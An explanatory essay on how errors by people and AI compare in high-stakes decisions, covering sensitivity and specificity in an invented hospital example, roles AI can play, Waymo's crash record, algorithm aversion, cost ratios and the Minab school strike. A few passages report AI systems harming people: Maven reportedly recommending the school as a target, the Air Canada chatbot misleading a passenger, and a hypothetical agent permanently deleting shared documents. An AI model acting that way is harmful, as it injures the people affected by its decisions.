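# Human Error, AI Error and the Design of Combined Systems for High-Stakes Decisions

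## Misses, false alarms and the ways people and AI share a decision

Doctors, judges, air traffic controllers and military commanders make decisions in which one mistake can take away someone's health, freedom or life. Artificial intelligence (AI) now contributes to many of these decisions, usually alongside people. The people, the AI and the rules that turn their judgments into one decision form a combined system. All of these parts affect how often the system is wrong and whether it tends to miss real problems or raise false alarms. Much of the vocabulary for describing these errors comes from medicine, where researchers have published counts of mistaken readings since at least the 1940s.

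A setting is high-stakes when an error can do severe harm that is hard to undo. The harm often falls on someone other than the person deciding, as when a radiologist overlooks a patient's tumour. *Article 7* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses similar criteria. It lets the European Commission add new uses to the list of "high-risk" ones, but the Commission must weigh how intense the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether they can opt out of the outcome, and how much weaker their position is than that of the organisation using the AI. The Commission must also consider how easily the outcome could be reversed, and harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, the US government's personnel office, OPM, tells agencies to consider whether a decision has a legal,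 material, binding or significant effect on someone, and also whether the AI's output is a principal basis for it.

### Counting errors

An imaginary hospital, whose figures are all invented, checks 10,000 scans for signs of a disease. The disease shows in 100 scans and not in the other 9,900, so the prevalence, or share of cases that have the condition, is 1 percent. A human reader and an AI separately read all the scans.

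Both people and AI can err in two ways. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the reader clears a case that has the condition, and a false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the reader flags a case that doesn't. The same errors occur in any detection task. An automatic braking system, for example, can fail to detect a pedestrian or brake hard for a shadow.

| | Human reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
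| Diseased scans flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Misses | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 200 | 390 |
| Healthy scans cleared | 9,700 | 9,510 |
| All errors | 220 | 400 |
| Error rate | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98.0% | 96.1% |

The error rate is the share of all cases decided wrongly, counting misses and false alarms equally. It can be misleading when the condition is rare. Someone who marked all 10,000 scans as clear would miss all 100 cases of disease, yet their error rate of 1.0 percent would be lower than that of either reader in the table.

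Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader flags, which is 80 of 100 for the human and 90 of 100 for the AI. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader clears, which is 9,700 of 9,900 for the human and 9,510 of 9,900 for the AI. So the AI misses half as many diseased cases as the human but raises nearly twice as many false alarms. Which reader is better depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and the table doesn't include that number.

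A patient whose scan has just been flagged wants to know how likely it is that the disease is really there, which is called the positive predictive value. The human reader flags 280 scans, of which 80 show disease, so a flag is right 29 percent of the time. For the AI it is 90 out of 480, or 19 percent. These figures are low, even though both readers correctly clear at least 96 percent of healthy scans, because only one in a hundred patients at the hospital has the disease. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for assessing clinical AI, works through a test with the same 80 percent sensitivity as the human reader and a much lower specificity, 87.5 percent, yet about 62 percent of that test's positive results are right. Its figures imply that a fifth of the people taking the test are ill, so false alarms make up a smaller share of the positive results. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical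 Research* explains that sensitivity and specificity are usually treated as stable properties of a test, while predictive values change with the prevalence of the disease in the group tested.

Stable error rates can still be changed. An AI reader typically produces a score for each scan, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a scan is flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The AI's 10 misses and 390 false alarms are its results at one threshold. Human readers have thresholds too, and a cautious radiologist flags more scans, but nobody can set a person's threshold directly.

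Many AI systems also attach a probability to each case. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the AI is right. Suppose the AI gave a 19 percent chance of disease to each of the 480 scans it flagged. Its calibration on those scans would be good, because 90 of them, or about 19 percent, do show disease. If it had given 90 percent instead, its misses and false alarms would be the same, but a doctor who believed the number might start treating hundreds of healthy people. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats calibration as crucial because poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment. It adds that researchers report calibration less often than they report how well a model's scores separate the sick from the well.

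### Four roles for AI

These measures don't depend on who acts on the AI's output. Medicine already had terms for how a new test fits with existing ones. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a new test can replace an existing one, come before it to decide who needs it, or be used in addition to it. For AI, it helps to separate four roles: deciding alone, advising a person, sorting cases among people, and checking a person's work.

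An AI decides alone when its output takes effect before anyone has looked at the case. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced that it had obtained European certification for software that reports screening mammograms (breast X-rays) as normal with no radiologist reading them. This could save radiologists a lot of time, because around 97 percent of screening images turn out normal, according to a company figure in The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. In Waymo's robotaxis, according to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), the AI makes all the normal driving decisions and remote staff step in when a situation is exceptional or complex. At the imaginary hospital, an AI allowed to clear scans by itself would clear 9,520 of them, and 10 patients with the disease would go home without a human having seen their images.

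Researchers have studied advising more than any other arrangement. In this arrangement, the AI recommends a decision and a person accepts or rejects it. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), a review of experiments, found 32 studies in which the AI advised others and only 2 in which it managed them. Human team members managed others in 20 studies and advised them in 4.

An AI meant only to advise can end up making the decision if the person responsible approves every recommendation without reading it. OPM generally does not consider an AI's output a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting it. Human oversight alone, meaning a person with the task and the power to notice and correct the AI's errors, is not enough for this exemption.

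An AI that sorts cases determines who reads each one, or how many people do, and leaves the verdict to them. European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram, and an AI can be used to allocate those readings. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) reviews thirteen publications, which include a family of designs where the AI determines how many humans, if any, read each examination. The imaginary hospital could send the 480 scans its AI flags to two radiologists and the other 9,520 to one. The ten diseased scans that the AI misses would then get only one reading each, fewer than the false alarms get.

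In checking, people decide first and the AI then reviews their decisions. The GEMINI study, which *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reported in March 2026, used an AI this way in the British breast screening programme. Two human readers examined every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided not to call the woman back but the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious regions marked on the image. At the imaginary hospital, the AI would review the 9,720 scans that the human reader had cleared, looking for the 20 misses among them.

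The same software can fill more than one role. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a review of AI for finding lung nodules, describes a program that radiologists can use as a checker after finishing their own reading, or as an adviser that marks the images while they read. Vara's product both sorts and decides, since it closes some normal cases and leaves the others to radiologists. An AI's rule for leaving some cases to a person is called deferral. *Who Does What?* (2026) divides the roles more finely, finding 17 for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in 113 papers on decision-making. One is to argue against a choice that somebody has already made.

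### Accuracy alone and accuracy in use

Unless the AI decides alone, its accuracy only partly determines the result. If a radiologist at the hospital sees the AI's flags and may overrule them, the two columns of the table aren't enough to calculate how many misses and false alarms the combined system will have. Those numbers also depend on whether the radiologist and the AI fail on the same scans, what the radiologist does when they disagree, and the rule for combining their judgments.

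A model can be much more accurate on its own than the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, which was worse than the control group.

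Some of the loss occurred when users described the problem to the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and across all conversations the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two thirds to three quarters of the time. More was lost because users often left the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. Testing the models alone would not have revealed these problems. All three models are well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions.

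The same gap can appear, less obviously, among trained clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where a language model reviewed the notes of clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) and raised a red alert when it classified something in them as wrong or harmful. Experts examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of the patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0 percent of the others. After statistical adjustment, the estimate favoured the AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Good advice does not guarantee better outcomes for patients, so studies need to measure both.

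### Where the right answers come from

Every figure so far depends on knowing which cases really had the condition. The imaginary hospital's 100 diseased scans are given as part of the example. A real hospital has to find out which cases are diseased, mainly by following patients to see what happens to them or by asking a panel of experts.

Follow-up tends to be lopsided. Xie and colleagues point out that doctors often do not investigate people with a negative result any further, so their true condition stays unknown. Suppose the hospital takes tissue samples only from the 280 patients whom the human reader flagged. It will confirm 80 cases of disease and 200 false alarms, but it will find no misses. The reader's sensitivity will appear to be 100 percent and the prevalence 0.8 percent, until some of the 20 patients whose disease the reader missed come back ill. The length of follow-up matters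 too. The Kenyan trial counted expert-adjudicated treatment failures over 14 days, so it would not have counted an error that took a month to do harm.

Expert panels can give a verdict immediately, and some questions can hardly be settled any other way. Bean and colleagues used three doctors' unanimous judgment as the correct course of action in each scenario, and four other doctors supplied the list of relevant conditions. But agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, describes a study in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic scans without knowing the original reports' conclusions. They had major disagreements with colleagues' earlier readings 26 percent of the time and with their own 32 percent of the time. Brady prefers the word "discrepancy" for many supposed errors, since "error" implies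 that there was one correct answer the reader should have reached.

Knowing the outcome further distorts reviewers' judgments. Brady cites research from 1993 on earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers found signs of cancer in 41 percent of the old images when they didn't know the diagnosis and in 75 percent when they did. The share counted as misses by the original readers could therefore be either figure, depending on what the reviewers knew.

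For some diseases, even the best available test is in doubt. One example is endometriosis, in which tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Doctors have traditionally confirmed it by surgery, with or without laboratory examination of the tissue. *The problem with the ‘truth’* (2026) argues that the known limits of both methods leave open which standard developers of a diagnostic AI should use. A model trained on one expert's labels may learn to reproduce that expert's opinion, including the mistakes. The way researchers design a study can also compromise the standard. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* tested AI software for reading X-rays of cats and dogs. According to a 2025 commentary, the researchers treated the majority opinion on each finding as the truth and counted the AI's opinion as one of the votes. There were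 fewer than six radiologists per case on average, so the software's vote could decide a close call in favour of its own answer.

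## Why people ask whether humans or AI err more, and what the answer leaves out

The imaginary hospital has error counts for a human reader and an AI, and someone must decide whether each scan is clear. Fewer errors are better, so it seems that whoever errs less should decide. People use this comparative argument to support automation when the AI has the better record and to oppose it when the AI has the worse one.

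If the hospital followed the argument, it would give all 10,000 scans to the human reader, who makes 220 errors against the AI's 400. It would also send home 20 patients with undetected disease, instead of the 10 the AI would miss. Many doctors would think that avoiding 190 false alarms doesn't justify missing 10 more patients, so at least one step in the argument needs to be examined. Still, the argument has a long history, and in one field the evidence for it is now very strong.

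### From formulas to chatbots

The American psychologist Paul Meehl assembled the classic evidence in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl compared two ways of forecasting what will happen to a person. In clinical prediction, a professional studies the information and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction, a formula fixed in advance turns the information into a forecast. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, on questions such as who would do well in training, who would reoffend on parole and who would recover from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, for example, university counsellors who had interviewed students and read their files predicted the students' grades no better than a formula that used only rank at school and an aptitude test score.

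Grove, Zald and colleagues later gathered 136 such studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. They did clearly better in nearly half of the studies and about as well as the clinicians in a similar number, while the clinicians did clearly better in eight. Part of the reason is that a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same facts. Meehl acknowledged that a clinician may know something rare and decisive that the formula leaves out, such as that the person has a broken leg.

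Because chatbots can take a patient's story as plain text, they have renewed interest in comparing AI with physicians. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of generative AI published between 2018 and June 2024. The models got the diagnosis right 52.1 percent of the time. Seventeen of the studies also tested physicians. Expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the models, and trainees were 0.6 points more accurate.

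Despite the near-tie, trainees could be much better or much worse than the models, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 15.7 points better to 14.5 points worse. Takita and colleagues also rated 63 of the 83 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small or the models might have seen the cases in training, but leaving those studies out changed the results little. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* notes that most of the studies didn't report in a standard way how they had questioned the models, so nobody can tell how much the wording mattered.

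The biggest limitation is that most of the studies tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) used a newer model, OpenAI's o3, in a system that asked questions and ordered tests one step at a time. The system correctly diagnosed 80 percent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while a group of generalist physicians averaged 20 percent. Even o3 is well behind the models of late 2026.

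The fourfold gap comes from a study in which the physicians had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, on cases that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist. A trial of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, which *In the search for the perfect prompt* contrasts with Takita's findings, also restricted the doctors. AMIE did better than 20 primary care physicians, but all the consultations took place by text, so the doctors had to type to actors playing patients instead of examining them. Both studies are good evidence that AI can reason well about a written case, but weaker evidence about how often doctors make mistakes at work.

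### Driverless cars

The comparative argument is strongest in driving, because serious mistakes usually lead to crashes, which leave records, and because Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, through June 2026. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have been in 841 more crashes that injured someone, and 55 more that caused serious injury or death. Those are reductions of 82 and 95 percent.

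| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same areas. It counted only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and left out freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded areas tend to have more crashes. Finally, it raised the injury benchmark to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police, according to a US government estimate.

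The headline percentage reductions in crashes depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's crash rate differs fairly little between cities, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco therefore has the largest percentage reduction, even though Waymo's crash rate is slightly higher there than in Phoenix.

A fairer benchmark could shrink the gap, but most of it would probably remain. Dropping the correction for unreported crashes altogether would lower the human rate from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage from 82 to about 74 percent. Limiting the comparison to newer cars makes even less difference. An insurance-claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models.

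The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers. Driverless-car companies have had to report even trivial bumps, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS therefore reviewed 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22 percent that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

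IIHS found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco, the city where Waymo's own injury figures look best. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human one, though that figure is based on few crashes. The IIHS and Waymo analyses cover different years and count different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes people would report. The city figures are less reliable than the overall result.

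Another dispute concerns robotaxis that are empty on their way to pick someone up, and so have nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28 percent of the driverless crashes compared had injured someone, against 66 percent of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44 percent, so empty seats account for about 42 percent of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. They can't account for most of Waymo's overall advantage, though, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo also reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

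Choosing which human drivers Waymo should have to beat is harder. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Sober and attentive drivers would be a higher standard, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Professional drivers are another possible standard, but Waymo says there are no public data for taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crash outcomes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a narrower comparison, a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover of Waymo and Uber drivers in San Francisco.

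The record also has limits that no benchmark can fix. The comparison covers surface streets in cities with little or no snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. Americans drive somewhat less than 100 million miles for each road death, so even 271 million miles is too few for a reliable fatality rate. Waymo does not publish one, but it counts deaths in its figure for serious injuries.

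Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the finding that Waymo is safer than human drivers, but calls "safer than humans" better than nothing and "still an unlivable standard." This is a good reason to demand safer robotaxis, streets and speed limits, but not to keep human drivers, who have the worse record. Waymo itself says the comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is enough.

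### What the comparison is good for

Without a human baseline, any machine that makes mistakes looks dangerous. Waymo reported 78 serious crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, but that number is hard to judge without knowing how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed the 78 crashes and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. Human drivers seemed to have made the overwhelming majority of the mistakes.

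Delaying self-driving cars can also lead to injuries, although the victims are hard to identify. On Waymo's figures, a city that kept its cars out for 10 million miles' worth of trips could expect around 31 more injury crashes than if the cars had replaced average human drivers. The surgeon and investor Jonathan Slotkin, in a *New York Times* essay quoted by Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers*, called rapid expansion "a public health imperative". Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument only works if the cars are safer, and a fault in shared software could appear in thousands of cars at once, so it supports early use with close monitoring more than it supports haste.

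Experimental evidence also suggests that people judge machines' mistakes more harshly than human ones. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do given their application details. Each participant first saw forecasts from a statistical model, a person, both or neither, then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's next forecasts or the person's. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had just seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

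Later work makes this look less like a general distrust of machines. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. Those participants were much more likely to use the model, and it mattered little whether they could change a forecast by a lot or only by a few points. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) gave people identical advice and varied only its stated source. Laypeople gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, though this preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. Experienced forecasters discounted the advice, which made them less accurate.

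The findings are reasonably consistent, since most of Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. People often seem to trust an algorithm at first and then abandon it too quickly once they see it make a mistake. The experiments mostly involved forecasts with small bonuses at stake, so they don't show how a surgeon or a judge would react. They do suggest that one well-publicised error could drive users away from a good system. A published comparison gives those users other evidence to weigh against that error.

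### What the comparison leaves out

We can safely assume that fewer errors are better only when the errors are of the same kind. Jang's study of driverless crashes tested whether they are by comparing the mix of crash types rather than crash rates. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between about a fifth and a little over half of the human share, depending on the definitions used. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

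The operators write the crash descriptions and could have described the cars' driving too favourably. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from these descriptions and found that its answers tended to follow the operator's framing. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the contact records.

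In driving, then, the differences between the kinds of error people and machines make mostly favour the machine, or at least don't count against it. At the hospital, some of these differences favour the machine and others favour people, which the error totals don't show.

Averages cause a separate problem, because the party with the worse record overall may be better on most cases. Suppose that 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 scans come from an old machine whose blurry images confuse the AI:

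| Errors | Human reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 scans from the old machine | 44 | 302 |
| 8,000 scans from newer machines | 176 | 98 |
| All 10,000 scans | 220 | 400 |

The totals in the bottom row are the same as before, and the human reader still makes fewer errors overall. But the totals don't show that the AI makes far fewer errors on the four-fifths of scans that don't come from the old machine. If the hospital gave the old machine's scans to the human and the rest to the AI, it would have 142 errors, fewer than either would make alone.

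Real medical comparisons have this weakness too. In *AI Performs Good Enough — Until You Need It to Be Right*, Grawitch (2026) objects that Takita's averages don't show how well a model will do on a simple case with little at stake or on a complicated one where a missed detail is serious. Grawitch adds that AI answers can sound equally confident when right and when wrong, so a user without medical knowledge may be unable to tell them apart. A trainee doctor with the same average accuracy works under a supervisor who can often recognize the wrong answers.

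The remaining premise, "someone must decide", is true in a sense but makes the choice look narrower than it is. The hospital can ask for a second reading or a better scan before anybody decides. It can also have both readers look at everything. Most systems in use combine people and machines in ways like these, and comparing the two separately can't predict how well they will do together, as the results of Bean's chatbot users showed.

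Even Waymo's record belongs to a combined system, which includes its remote staff. The crash figures already include whatever good or harm the staff do, so their role doesn't weaken the case for the service. But because the figures describe that whole system, they can't be applied to the partly automated cars sold to the public, in which the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. IIHS warns that those systems bring their own risks, because monotony wears down attention and many drivers trust the technology too much.

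### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that about 120 children were killed.

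US forces were using Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that analyses satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Newsweek reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It is still disputed whether Maven, the people using it or the information they gave it was to blame for the school strike. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, reported that faulty intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays those findings, but its headline mentions only AI as a cause. EconoTimes, also citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

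Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

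If a person did approve the strike, that would establish who had the authority to stop it, but not whether that person had the time, or recent enough images, to see that the target was a school. An old photograph, a recommendation based on it and a hurried approval could each be a necessary part of the same error, in which case it would make no sense to count the error as only human or only AI.

No one can yet say whether Maven makes targeting more or less accurate. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, cites a Reuters report that the system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. To find out, investigators would need to know how many of those strikes hit something they should not have, and how often analysts without Maven make the same mistake. The argument that "someone must decide" is also weakest here, because a commander who is unsure about a building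 can often wait or leave it alone. Hudson argues for a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians.

### When the comparison settles the matter

Waymo's record is nearly enough to decide whether its cars or people should drive on the streets where the cars now operate. The cars are in fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in every category the company lists, from collisions at intersections to those with cyclists. The advantage is large enough to remain after allowing for disputes about the benchmark. The figures also come from the service as it runs now, and the main alternative to that service is the ordinary driver whom the benchmark represents.

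Evidence like this exists for few other systems, even in the same industry. US rules require robotaxi companies to report their crashes but not their mileage. Only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. IIHS president David Harkey said current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

The hospital can use its counts to design an arrangement and to check later whether that arrangement beats the human reader working alone. But it can't choose an arrangement just from the counts, because it hasn't yet decided how many false alarms it would accept to avoid a miss.

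## What makes an error tolerable

Both of the hospital's readers make errors, so the hospital has to accept some. An error is tolerable if its likelihood, its severity and the chance of catching and undoing it are acceptable for a stated use. The use matters because the harm from the same error can range from trivial to disastrous. An email filter that wrongly hides one message in a thousand is acceptable for newsletters but not for court summonses.

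An error rate is of little use for judging a system unless we also know how severe the errors are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, which both handle 80 percent of their file-management tasks correctly. When the first agent fails, it puts documents in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to fix. The second has permanently deleted shared documents.

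An error also does less harm if it is reversible and somebody notices it in time. Another test usually reveals a false alarm at the hospital within weeks. A miss is more harmful and also harder to catch, because nothing prompts a second look until the patient falls ill.

Predictable errors are easier to guard against. As Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Both habits exist because people knew which mistakes to expect.

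Whether an error is tolerable also depends on who bears the harm. Rabanser and colleagues recount the case of an Air Canada passenger who bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a discount later. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered it to pay damages. Without that ruling, the passenger would have paid for an error made by a system that he hadn't chosen and that saved the airline money. An organisation that saves money by using a system while other people pay for the errors is a poor judge of which errors are tolerable.

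### Tolerable, excusable and unavoidable errors

Whether an error is excusable depends on whether the person who made it took reasonable care. A radiologist who overlooks a faint tumour at the end of a double shift may deserve no blame, but the hospital still shouldn't tolerate the misses that double shifts cause. A clerk who carelessly types a birth date in the wrong century has no excuse, but the mistake is tolerable if the software rejects the date immediately. Software can't deserve blame, so when an AI errs, the question is whether the people who built it, bought it or relied on it took reasonable care.

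An error is unavoidable if nobody could have prevented it with the means available. That can be a reason to give up the activity, although people sometimes treat it as a reason to accept the error. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work in Great Britain, gives the example of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen. Britain banned its manufacture and use in 1967 because exposure is so hard to control. Many avoidable errors, however, are tolerable. A hospital could have five radiologists read every scan and would probably find a few more cases of disease, but other patients would wait longer for their scans.

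### The cost ratio

The hospital can compare its two readers once it decides how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The expected cost of a reader's errors is:

expected cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

The cost ratio is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. With a ratio of 50, the human reader's 20 misses and 200 false alarms are as bad as 20 × 50 + 200 = 1,200 false alarms, and the AI's 10 misses and 390 false alarms are as bad as 10 × 50 + 390 = 890.

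| Cost ratio | Human reader | AI | Better reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 490 | Human |
| 19 | 580 | 580 | Equal |
| 50 | 1,200 | 890 | AI |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the AI is better, although it makes 400 errors and the human makes 220. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, the human is better. The break-even ratio is 19, because the AI makes 10 fewer misses but 190 more false alarms, or 19 for each miss avoided. Someone who thinks avoiding 190 false alarms can't justify missing 10 more patients is assuming a ratio above 19, perhaps without having thought of a number.

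The ratio depends on how much worse the disease gets before someone finds it, how risky the follow-up test is, and how much weight people give to weeks of needless worry, so it can't be calculated from the scans. Reasonable people will disagree about it, and patients may disagree with doctors. But the hospital can choose between these two readers without an exact figure. It only has to decide whether one miss is worse than 19 false alarms, which would be easy for a fatal disease with a safe follow-up test.

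The same reasoning gives a rule for single scans. Suppose the probability that a scan shows disease is *p*. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm, since the flag is wrong only if the patient is healthy. Clearing it has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a miss. Flagging is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which happens when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

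If missing a disease is 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the hospital should flag any scan with a probability of disease above 1/51, or about 2 percent. It should therefore flag a scan even if it is 97 percent likely to be healthy. If missing a disease is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

The rule can show whether an AI's current threshold is a good one. Suppose that lowering it would flag 62 more scans, of which 2 show disease. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, avoiding the 2 misses prevents 100 units of harm and the 60 extra false alarms add 60, so the change is worthwhile. If a miss is only 10 times as harmful, the change prevents 20 units and still adds 60, so it is not worthwhile. The rule gives the same results, because about 3 percent of the extra scans show disease, which is above the cutoff of about 2 percent for a ratio of 50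 but below the cutoff of about 9 percent for a ratio of 10.

All this requires good calibration. If the AI gives each scan in a group a 1 percent chance of disease, but 4 percent of them are diseased, a hospital that flags scans at 2 percent or above will clear scans it should flag.

In some fields a false alarm is worse than a miss. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 91 percent.

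### How safety engineers set limits

Ranking two readers by expected cost shows which is better, but even the better one might be too dangerous to use. Safety regulators therefore also set limits.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts risks into three bands. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) rules out an activity with an unacceptable risk whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Broadly acceptable risks are those that people would regard as trivial in daily life. Tolerable risks fall between the two. People accept them in return for some benefit, on the understanding that the risks are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically. HSE first published this framework in 1988 and still relies on it.

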